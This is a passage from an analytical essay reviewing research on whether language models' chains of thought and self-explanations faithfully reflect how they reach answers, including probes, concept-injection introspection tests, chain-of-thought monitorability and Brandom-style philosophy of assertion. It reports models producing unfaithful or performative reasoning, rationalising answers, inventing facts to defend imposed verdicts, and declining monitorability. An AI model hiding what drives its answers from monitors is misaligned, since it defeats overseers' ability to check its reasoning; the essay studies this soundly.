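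However, a step can support an answer without being necessary to it. Suppose a review calls a film slow, badly acted and far too long, and the model lists all three complaints before it answers "negative". If someone deletes one complaint, the other two still support that answer. People's beliefs work like this too. I can believe that a shop is shut because the lights are off and because there is a sign on the door, when either would have convinced me. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard problem for the idea that a belief is based only on reasons without which the person would not hold it. In maths, a later step often repeats an earlier result, so the result may remain in the text after someone deletes the step that derived it.

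Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to explain a necessity of 0.1%, which is absurd for a film review. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so GPT-5.4 has at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes would be enough to explain the low necessity, because if either one loses a step, the other still leads to the answer.

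One of the paper's experiments fits the redundancy explanation rather well. It compared reviews containing a single cue with reviews containing conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. We should expect this if the models use their reasoning steps but seldom need any particular one when all the evidence points the same way. Mixed reviews may also be harder, so that the models rely more on their reasoning. Under either explanation, a low score on easy reviews does not show that a model's reasoning generally has no effect on its answers.

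The high scores also need careful interpretation. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given a single reasoning step, o4-mini matched its earlier answer 1.6% of the time, which suggests that it often returned no usable label. The test could have counted that as a changed answer. The same concern applies to Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which got 3% of the reviews right when it had to answer without a reasoning chain. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model cannot answer without reasoning, but a model that always gave a label should get about half of the reviews right even by guessing. Their claim about reinforcement learning has another weakness. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, and they classified its reasoning mode as lacking reinforcement learning partly because of how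 it behaved in these tests.

Deleting the whole chain can also be a misleading test of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much two models' answer probabilities shifted when the chain was removed. The shift was smaller in the model that was more faithful by an outside criterion.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to separate what supports a step from what the model depends on in writing it. For every step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then estimate how much information the model draws from those steps, D₂, and how much it draws from the other earlier steps, D₁. The unfaithful share is

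D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose that step 5 follows from steps 2 and 3, but the model would have been less likely to write it without a wild guess in step 1. D₁ includes the guess's influence. Across maths and multi-step question answering, more unfaithful dependence was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answers were correct. So a run of correct answers is poor evidence that a model's chains are faithful. The score holds the question fixed and measures dependence only on earlier steps, so a hint in the question could influence the answer without raising the score.

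A model may also invent reasons for an answer and still rely on reasons when it answers. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested LLaDA-8B on 500 factual claims that came with evidence. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of a text in any order, so he could fix either the verdict or the justification and have the model supply the other. When he fixed a wrong verdict, the model defended it in 56% of cases, usually with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44%, it wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict. He then fixed these justifications, hid words such as "true" and "false", and had the model fill in the verdict. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it worked from justifications that people had written. When the order was left open, LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps. When Devasier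 made it write most of the justification first, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification led to wrong verdicts on claims it had often judged correctly.

### Reading the network's internal states

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the models at various points and made them answer immediately. They then used another language model, as a monitor, to judge whether the partial chain of thought indicated a final answer.

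On MMLU questions, which mostly call for recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. This difference is near zero if each new stretch of text helps both about equally. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

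They describe the easy cases as performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing as if it had not yet decided. Part of the evidence for this is strong. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of what the models wrote on the easy questions therefore did little for accuracy.

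It is less clear that the chains misrepresent anything. A probe can find information that the network is not using, although the forced answers avoid this problem because the model itself gives them. The monitor could identify an answer only once the text indicated one, and people who write out a proof also tend to put the conclusion last, even when they already knew it. An answer that began as a hunch can also come to depend on reasons, if the model would have dropped the answer had those reasons failed. Boppana and colleagues found some sign of this. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a great deal, though the researchers could not consistently show that the two happened at the same moment.

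Probes only read activations. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), changed them. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe activations as a small number of active features, which researchers treat as concepts. They ran five small models, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, on maths, logic and science questions. Each model answered once directly and once after a chain of thought. The researchers identified the concepts that were active at the answer in both runs, subtracted them from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

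Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared concepts)

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other concepts at random, which had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared in the text of the chain.

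A large Δp is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because the question is present in both runs and a shared concept may come from it rather than the chain. Removing the shared concepts from the run with the chain also lowered the probability, but that does not show where they came from. The researchers also considered only cases in which the two runs gave the same answer, which excludes those where reasoning changed the answer. The experiment does show that two runs can have much the same concepts active even when those concepts have little effect on the answer.

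### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A plausible explanation for the contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond is that the network has little need for the chain when it can answer in a single pass, but on longer problems it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds on this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which suggests thinking of a chain less as a narrative about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning.

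METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), if a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. A clue such as a professor's opinion takes no working out, so a model can follow it without writing anything down. METR's result is therefore encouraging for catching an AI system in the middle of a complicated plan, but not much help in finding out whether an applicant's name changed a loan decision.

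Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect such things from a model's chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 statement that monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in previous models.

Developers may be able to train models to write more faithful chains of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain if it helps a reader predict what the model would do in a different case. They give a model a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, is given the chain and answer from the first version and predicts the answer to the second. If the cue changed the answer and the chain mentions this, the simulator can predict the change. If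 the chain leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and the researchers train on the rewrite once it leads to the right prediction. The training is meant to make the model report when it has followed a cue, rather than to stop it from following cues.

A model could game a simple version of this by blaming the cue every time, so Hase and Potts score the monitor by

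G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. If it flags everything, the G-mean is zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points on questions with cues. When the second question was instead a more general variation, such as one that asked for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also failed to carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. A model that had learned to report whatever moved its answer should have managed both, so it had probably learned something narrower, such as to own up to the kind of suggestion it had met in training.

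## What a model knows about why it answered

Unlike a chain of thought, a self-explanation comes after the answer and can't have helped produce it, but it might still accurately report what produced it. When a friend tells me she took the back road to avoid traffic, I believe her, even though she probably didn't recite this reason to herself as she turned. It is less clear that a language model's explanation draws on anything except a wide knowledge of what people say when asked why they did something.

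### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's self-explanations are not explanations at all. The argument has four steps:

1. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation in a further run of next-token prediction.
2. That run has no access to facts about how the model produced the output, such as the training data, weights and activations involved.
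3. A text can reflect such facts only if the process that writes it has access to them.
4. So the text does not explain the output.

Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. This reply deserved no more trust than the original citation, since the same program had produced both in the same way. Sarkar wants chatbots to respond to requests for an explanation by first notifying users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offering arguments for and against what they wrote. This is good advice where users can check the arguments themselves.

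The first step is true but proves little, since a person's account of a choice also comes from the brain that made the choice. The argument depends on the second step, which is only partly true. A model has no record of which training texts shaped a given answer, but it can draw on its earlier activations. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute activations at every token and use them in the computation at later tokens. If the explanation follows in the same conversation, the program keeps the activations from the question and answer, or computes them again. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the same weights are also at work both times, so the network might in effect repeat part of the earlier computation. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, though none of this guarantees that the network uses its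 access to write a true report. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared a model's account of a sum with what went on inside it. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out which of its internal features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They found two paths that ran in parallel:

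- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a kind of table entry for that pair, which activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The network then combined the results. Only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5, and the model answered 95.

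When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method schools teach: it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The account is partly right, because both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the tracing showed a rough estimate instead of a carried 1. The researchers also traced the longer prompt used for this exchange and found the same features, so its wording had not led the model to add differently.

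The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately. Training shifted its weights towards whatever got sums right, whereas it learned to describe addition from people who wrote down the method they had been taught. The description justifies the answer 95, but it is a rationalisation because the model did not get the answer by carrying the 1. One sum in one fairly small model isn't enough to establish how often self-explanations are false, and the researchers' diagrams capture only part of the computation. But the case shows that a system can perform a procedure reliably without being able to say what the procedure is.

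### Checking an explanation against later answers

Tracing a network takes a lot of work and requires access to its weights. Madsen and colleagues devised a test that requires only the ability to ask the model questions. In their example, they give Llama2 70B the résumé of someone with a biology degree, and it answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. They ask it to change at most five words so that its answer would be yes, and it changes the degree to computer science. They then give the edited résumé to the model in a fresh session. If the answer is now yes, the explanation implied by the edit passes the test.

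Madsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation in a similar way. A model either listed the words it needed for its answer or blacked them out itself, and it passed if it could no longer answer without them. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama2, lists of words for Mistral 7B and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. Llama2 70B's edits worked only on film reviews, and its lists only on two of the other tasks. They concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

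Passing the test shows that an explanation predicts what the model will do, but not that the model consulted anything inside itself, because anyone who knows the job market could have suggested swapping biology for computer science. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass just by imitating people well enough both when it answers and when it explains. Later research has therefore concentrated on ruling out such guesses, a problem psychologists had already faced when studying people.

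### People who explain choices they did not make

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose each pair, so position seems to have mattered a good deal. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations infer the causes of their choices from common ideas about why people choose things, rather than observing those causes. In several studies, outsiders who had only heard the situation described named much the same causes as the people who had been in it.

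In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Three times per person, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, or at most 26% if we include those who said later that they had suspected something. In most of the other trials, they defended a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

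So a speaker who gives a fluent but false self-explanation may still have some self-knowledge, as people do. Sarkar also grants that people rarely explain themselves by describing the mechanism in their heads. But the comparison with people gives less support to the claim that language models have self-knowledge than it may seem to. The position of the stockings influenced the shoppers' choices, but none of them chose for that reason, and a person can miss such an influence and still know what she is trying to do. A shopper asked what she came in for will say "stockings", and she will hardly ever be wrong. As the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe stressed, she doesn't find this out by watching herself. She had the intention before she set out, and it guided her to the shop. Experiments on people can't show whether a model has this kind of knowledge of anything it does.

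### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests a test for models. If a model has information about itself that it could not have got from human writing, it should describe itself better than an outsider with the same evidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model trained on the same behaviour. Binder and colleagues noted that the model might do this by simulating itself. Similarly, I can say how I would answer if asked for the capital of France, because I can think of the answer now, but this doesn't show me how I retrieve it.

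In other experiments, a predictor with no access to the model's activations does just as well as the model. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The labels concerned conflicts between what a model had learned, such as that the capital of France is Paris, and a false statement in the prompt, such as that it is Rome. On two versions of the task, Gemma 3 27B had predicted 48% and 42% of the labels correctly. A simple classifier that saw only two words from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%. The model may have had some access to its activations, but it could have reached its scores without any.

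Beating an outsider is not enough either, as the Binder study shows. A report amounts to self-knowledge only if it depends on the internal state it describes. Testing this is awkward because the text and the weights together fix a model's activations, so in ordinary use a researcher cannot keep both the same and vary the state. She has to change the weights by training or interfere with the activations directly. If T is the text, Z the internal state and R the report, she wants to know whether

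P(R | T, Z set to z₁) ≠ P(R | T, Z set to z₂)

and whether the report is true in both cases. A guess based on human writing would be the same each time, because the text is the same.

According to Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models in 2025 to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model choosing between flats might learn to count rent three times as heavily as daylight. The models then accurately reported these weights, which no one could have guessed from people's usual preferences. This is close to what a user wants to know when she asks why, since the weights partly determine the choice. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have been reporting a stored fact about themselves, just as someone can know that he is stingy without noticing how it affects a particular purchase.

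### Injected concepts

Experiments by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, first released in 2025, interfere with the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the model does not work out its state by reading its own output.
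- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the state as a state of its own, and does not merely turn it into words.

The last condition excludes a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because a researcher has stimulated the units that make that word more likely.

Lindsey found the pattern for a word by recording a model's activations after a request to "tell me about" it and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. Across 50 randomly chosen words, with the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In those trials, it reported the injection before the word had appeared in its output. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the reply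 denied that there was any injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. A model can therefore use activations from before an output when it says whether it meant that output. It can also be wrong in a way that resembles choice blindness, since Opus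 4.1 claimed a word that Lindsey had chosen.

Replications in models with public weights have had less flattering results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the models had even a vague sense of the concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, but the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald think the model does detect that something is unusual and then makes up what it was, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

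Their control questions are also a reason for some caution about the detection. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so a general readiness to agree does not explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

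Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are specifically detecting their internal states. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both done reasonably well on a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too, so they may just be sensitive to anything unusual. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

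That is a fair conclusion about those models. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to it. They also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. A person can notice a tune in her head without knowing that she heard it in a lift that morning. But they are right that correct answers alone cannot establish introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold would give many correct answers, but no one would say it was introspecting.

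The results also depend on prompts and training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-72B detected injections with 88.6% accuracy when the prompt included a document about introspection, but the same sort of document lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little fine-tuning enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts outside the training set, without false alarms. So models may be capable of more than they show by default. But training can also build a detector for one kind of tampering, which would be little use to someone who wants to know why a model rejected their loan application.

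### What a model can put into words

To explain a decision, a model has to report the states that influenced it, and these may not be the states that it is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which states a model can put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the activations at the final layer, from which the network reads off the next token. They averaged this effect over the current and later tokens in 1,000 prompts:

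J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

h_layer stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h_final for those at the last layer. Combined with the network's usual final step, J turns the activations at any moment into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, even if not immediately. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these words can account for. It made up at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

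In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately for that of another concept. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. This is not very surprising, because the method for finding the J-space picks out patterns by their effect on what the model says.

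More surprisingly, the J-space also matters when a model reasons silently. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has "spider" in its J-space, although the word is not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. For questions like this, the model can report the representation that leads to its answer. If it then explains that it was thinking of a spider, the explanation could be true because it draws on the same representation that produced the answer.

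Other tasks largely bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The swap changed the model's answers about the language but not whatever controlled the language it wrote in. The researchers liken the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech and deliberate thought. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their queries.

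This may help explain the case of 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 rose to the top of its J-space before the answer, 49. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not how it did each addition, and so describe the schoolbook method instead.

A correct report can also come from a different representation than the behaviour it describes. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages whose lines were all about the same length. When the model continued one of them, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no number for the length appeared in its J-space. When they asked for the length, numbers appeared there and the model correctly answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but did not move its line breaks. If someone asked this model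 why it had ended a line where it did, it could cite the right length without reporting the state that made it stop.

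## Giving a reason as taking on a commitment

When a friend tells me that she took the back road to avoid traffic, she takes on a commitment as well as reporting on herself. If I reply that there was no traffic that day, she has to defend what she said, correct it or take it back. A model could report the cause of its answer perfectly without having that obligation, just as a thermostat could print an accurate account of why it turned on the heating without anyone expecting it to defend the account. Whether a model is committed to the reasons it gives depends on what a speaker takes on by giving a reason.

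### Keeping score

Much of the recent debate about giving reasons starts from Wilfrid Sellars. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), he argued that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify and challenge claims, and not describing it empirically. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things might be as reliable as a child who says the same words. But the child also knows that a red thing is not green, and she will reconsider if someone tells her that the light in the room is red. Although we can infer from the squawk that the object is red, the parrot can't infer anything from it or defend it.

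Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, someone who asserts that 221 is not prime takes on a commitment to that claim and becomes answerable for it. She also lets her listeners rely on it in their own reasoning. Entitlement is her right to make the claim. She can show it by giving a reason, and she can lose it if someone raises a good objection. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. People are often committed to incompatible claims, but they can't be entitled to both.

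Brandom also uses incompatibility to say when one claim follows from another. If Inc(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then

p entails q if and only if Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p)

"221 is divisible by 13" entails "221 is not prime" because every claim that rules out the conclusion, such as "221 has only two factors", also rules out the premise.

Muhammad (2026) explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that Brandom thinks understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would count as evidence for it and what it excludes. All three depend on what else we accept. For example, "It's red" is a reason to think a berry is ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry.

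Listeners therefore have to keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls keeping score. The score can include commitments that the speaker doesn't recognise. Someone who says that a berry is red and that it is a blackberry is committed to the claim that it is unripe, even if she doesn't know what colour ripe blackberries are.

### Alice, Bob and the rain

Suppose Alice tells Bob it will rain this afternoon. Bob's score for her now includes a commitment to that claim. Unless he has reason to doubt it, he also treats her as entitled to it, so he can use it himself. He has washing on the line, which Alice knows nothing about, and concludes that he should bring it in.

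Then he notices that the sky is clear and asks how she knows. Alice became responsible for answering that question when she made the claim. She says that she saw the forecast, a second commitment that supports the first. Bob objects that forecasts are often wrong. She grants this, which weakens her entitlement, but restores it by adding that her brother has just phoned from a town twenty miles upwind, where it is pouring. Bob is satisfied and tells Carol to bring in her washing too. If Carol asks how he knows, he can say that Alice told him, and Carol can take her doubts to Alice. If the afternoon stays dry, they can both complain to Alice, who should admit that she was wrong. They may trust her less about the weather next time.

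If a chatbot with access to weather data takes Alice's place, many of the moves look the same. The chatbot can write that it will rain, cite the forecast, concede that forecasts can be wrong and add a radar reading. Bob can draw the same conclusion about his washing, and the radar reading is as good a reason as the brother's phone call. He can also keep a list of what the chatbot has claimed and point out any conflicts.

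*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes exchanges like this as one-sided, because a model's outputs can lead people to keep score although the model keeps no score itself. A model can do some of the scorekeeping, since its earlier claims stay in its input and it can often list them and find a contradiction. But keeping score in Brandom's sense also means holding others responsible and accepting responsibility in return.

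That part is much more doubtful. Carol can raise her doubts with the chatbot, but in a new conversation it may have no record of what it told Bob and may tell her something else. If the afternoon stays dry and Bob complains, the chatbot will probably apologise, but the apology need not make it more careful with the next person. Bob can trust it less, as he would a barometer that had been wrong. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) cites Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and an indicator, which we learn from by observing it. A barometer is an indicator. If it points to rain and none comes, Bob has relied on poor evidence, but no one has let him down.

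### Following a rule or only fitting one

Some philosophers think that a model cannot take Alice's place at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. To give a reason, a speaker has to undertake a commitment.
2. To undertake a commitment, a speaker has to respond to norms as norms, which means treating what she says as correct or incorrect and adjusting it accordingly.
3. Language models only conform to regularities.
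4. So language models do not give reasons.

Sambrotta (2026) defends an argument of this kind in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. Its conclusion is about the act of giving a reason. Even if that conclusion is true, when a model writes 13 × 17 = 221, the equation still supports the claim that 221 is not prime.

If giving a reason means doing what Alice does, the first premise is hard to deny. It is less clear how much a speaker has to understand to undertake a commitment. Brandom gives the example of taking the queen's shilling, an old custom in which a man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, whatever he thought he was doing. So someone can undertake a commitment without realising it, because other people treat what he did as binding. But the recruit was able to understand obligations in general, and the officers could punish him if he deserted.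 The second premise is therefore more plausible as a condition on who can have commitments than as a description of what happens each time someone undertakes one.

The premise about regularities relies on an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then 1,004 and 1,008. These numbers fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". If following a rule only meant fitting one, the pupil would have made no mistake, because any series of numbers fits some rule. For this reason, Brandom rejects the view that rules are only regularities, which he calls regularism. Sambrotta argues that models are in the pupil's position, with outputs that fit the patterns of good inference but no grasp of those patterns as something they ought to follow.

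The example of the pupil shows that fitting a pattern is not enough for following a rule, but it leaves open whether a system with a statistical mechanism can follow one. Sambrotta himself argued in an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023), that whether someone follows a rule does not depend on any inner representation or process. If so, the way a network computes its next token can't count against its following a rule. Whether the model follows a rule depends instead on its having the right place in a practice of correcting and being corrected.

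Sambrotta's better argument is about how people and models come to take part in such a practice. A child learns what claims are because adults correct her as someone who has made one and has to answer for it. A model learns which words tend to follow which others, and he thinks that fine-tuning on human feedback only gives it more statistics of the same sort. This description of the training is out of date, since developers now also reward models for answers that a program has found to be correct. But such a reward changes the weights without the model having to treat anything as a correction, much as food can train a rat to press a lever.

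Models do something more like accepting a correction within a conversation, where they often change an answer in a way that depends on the objection. There is no agreed test for whether they are responding to a norm or imitating such a response well, and Sambrotta denies that any test of behaviour could settle it. His view raises a problem about people too, because we have only ever judged other people's grasp of norms by talking to them and watching what they do.

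Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also uses Brandom's theory but is much more open to counting AI systems as rational agents. He argues that the great complexity of neural networks doesn't rule this out, and that a system can have a place in the space of reasons if it can take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta could agree with that, but the two differ over what playing the game requires, and in particular whether making the right moves is enough. Muhammad thinks it isn't, and regards models' explanations as tools that people use within the space of reasons.

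Brandom's theory may seem well suited to language models, because it explains meaning by the inferences that connect claims rather than by a speaker's contact with the world. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explore how well the theory fits the way transformers work. Brandom also separates sapience, the ability to understand concepts and reason with them, from sentience, the kind of awareness that animals have. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's "Sapience without sentience" (2026) as part of recent work suggesting that sapience may not require sentience, contrary to a common view. This would remove one obstacle for models. Sambrotta replies that the crucial question is whether anything can reason with concepts if no one can hold it accountable. Even if Simonelli is right about sentience, then, a model still needs some form of accountability.

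### What kind of claim a chatbot makes

If a chatbot tells a user that her flight leaves from gate 12, there are at least five accounts of what has happened:

| Account | What the sentence is | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine assertion | A claim by the chatbot | The chatbot |
| Proxy assertion | A claim that a company or person makes through the chatbot | That company or person |
| Proto-assertion | An early form of assertion, like a young child's | The chatbot, but only in part |
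| Make-believe | A prop that the user treats as if someone had asserted it | No one, outside the pretence |
| No assertion | A simulation of a claim, or a signal | No one as its speaker |

Almotahari quotes an argument from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller that computers can make genuine assertions. An announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion if an employee makes it. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way if a computer makes it, so Freiman and Miller conclude that it is an assertion then too. It probably is, but that doesn't make the computer the speaker. If the gate is wrong, passengers complain to the airport or the airline whether a person or a computer read it out. The example therefore fits proxy assertion better.

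Sambrotta objects to the proxy account on the grounds that a typical chatbot conversation has no identifiable party on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. This seems right when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the causes of the First World War, since its developer has no official view on them. The objection is much less convincing when an airline's chatbot answers a question about the airline's fares.

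In Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne's account of proto-assertion, a model can be partway to asserting, like a child learning to talk. Sambrotta replies that models are responding to different norms, the statistical ones, rather than having partly mastered the norms of inference. The comparison also has a weakness he doesn't mention, since a child who is corrected after saying something false will usually do better the next day, whereas a correction in a chat does not normally change the model's weights.

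The idea of degrees is still useful, and Leighton's version of it, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, doesn't depend on children. Leighton separates being responsive to norms, which includes adjusting and repairing what one says, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one accountable. Models do the first but not the second. This fits the conversation about rain well, since the chatbot could repair its claim but had hardly given Bob its word.

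Fintan Mallory, in "Fictionalism about chatbots" (2023), treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe. On his view, a user treats the chatbot's text as if someone had asserted it, and she can still learn something true from the pretence. If I say that Lecce is in the heel of Italy, I am pretending that Italy is a boot, but you learn where Lecce is. But many users don't seem to be pretending. Someone who walks to gate 12 because of a chatbot's answer has simply believed it.

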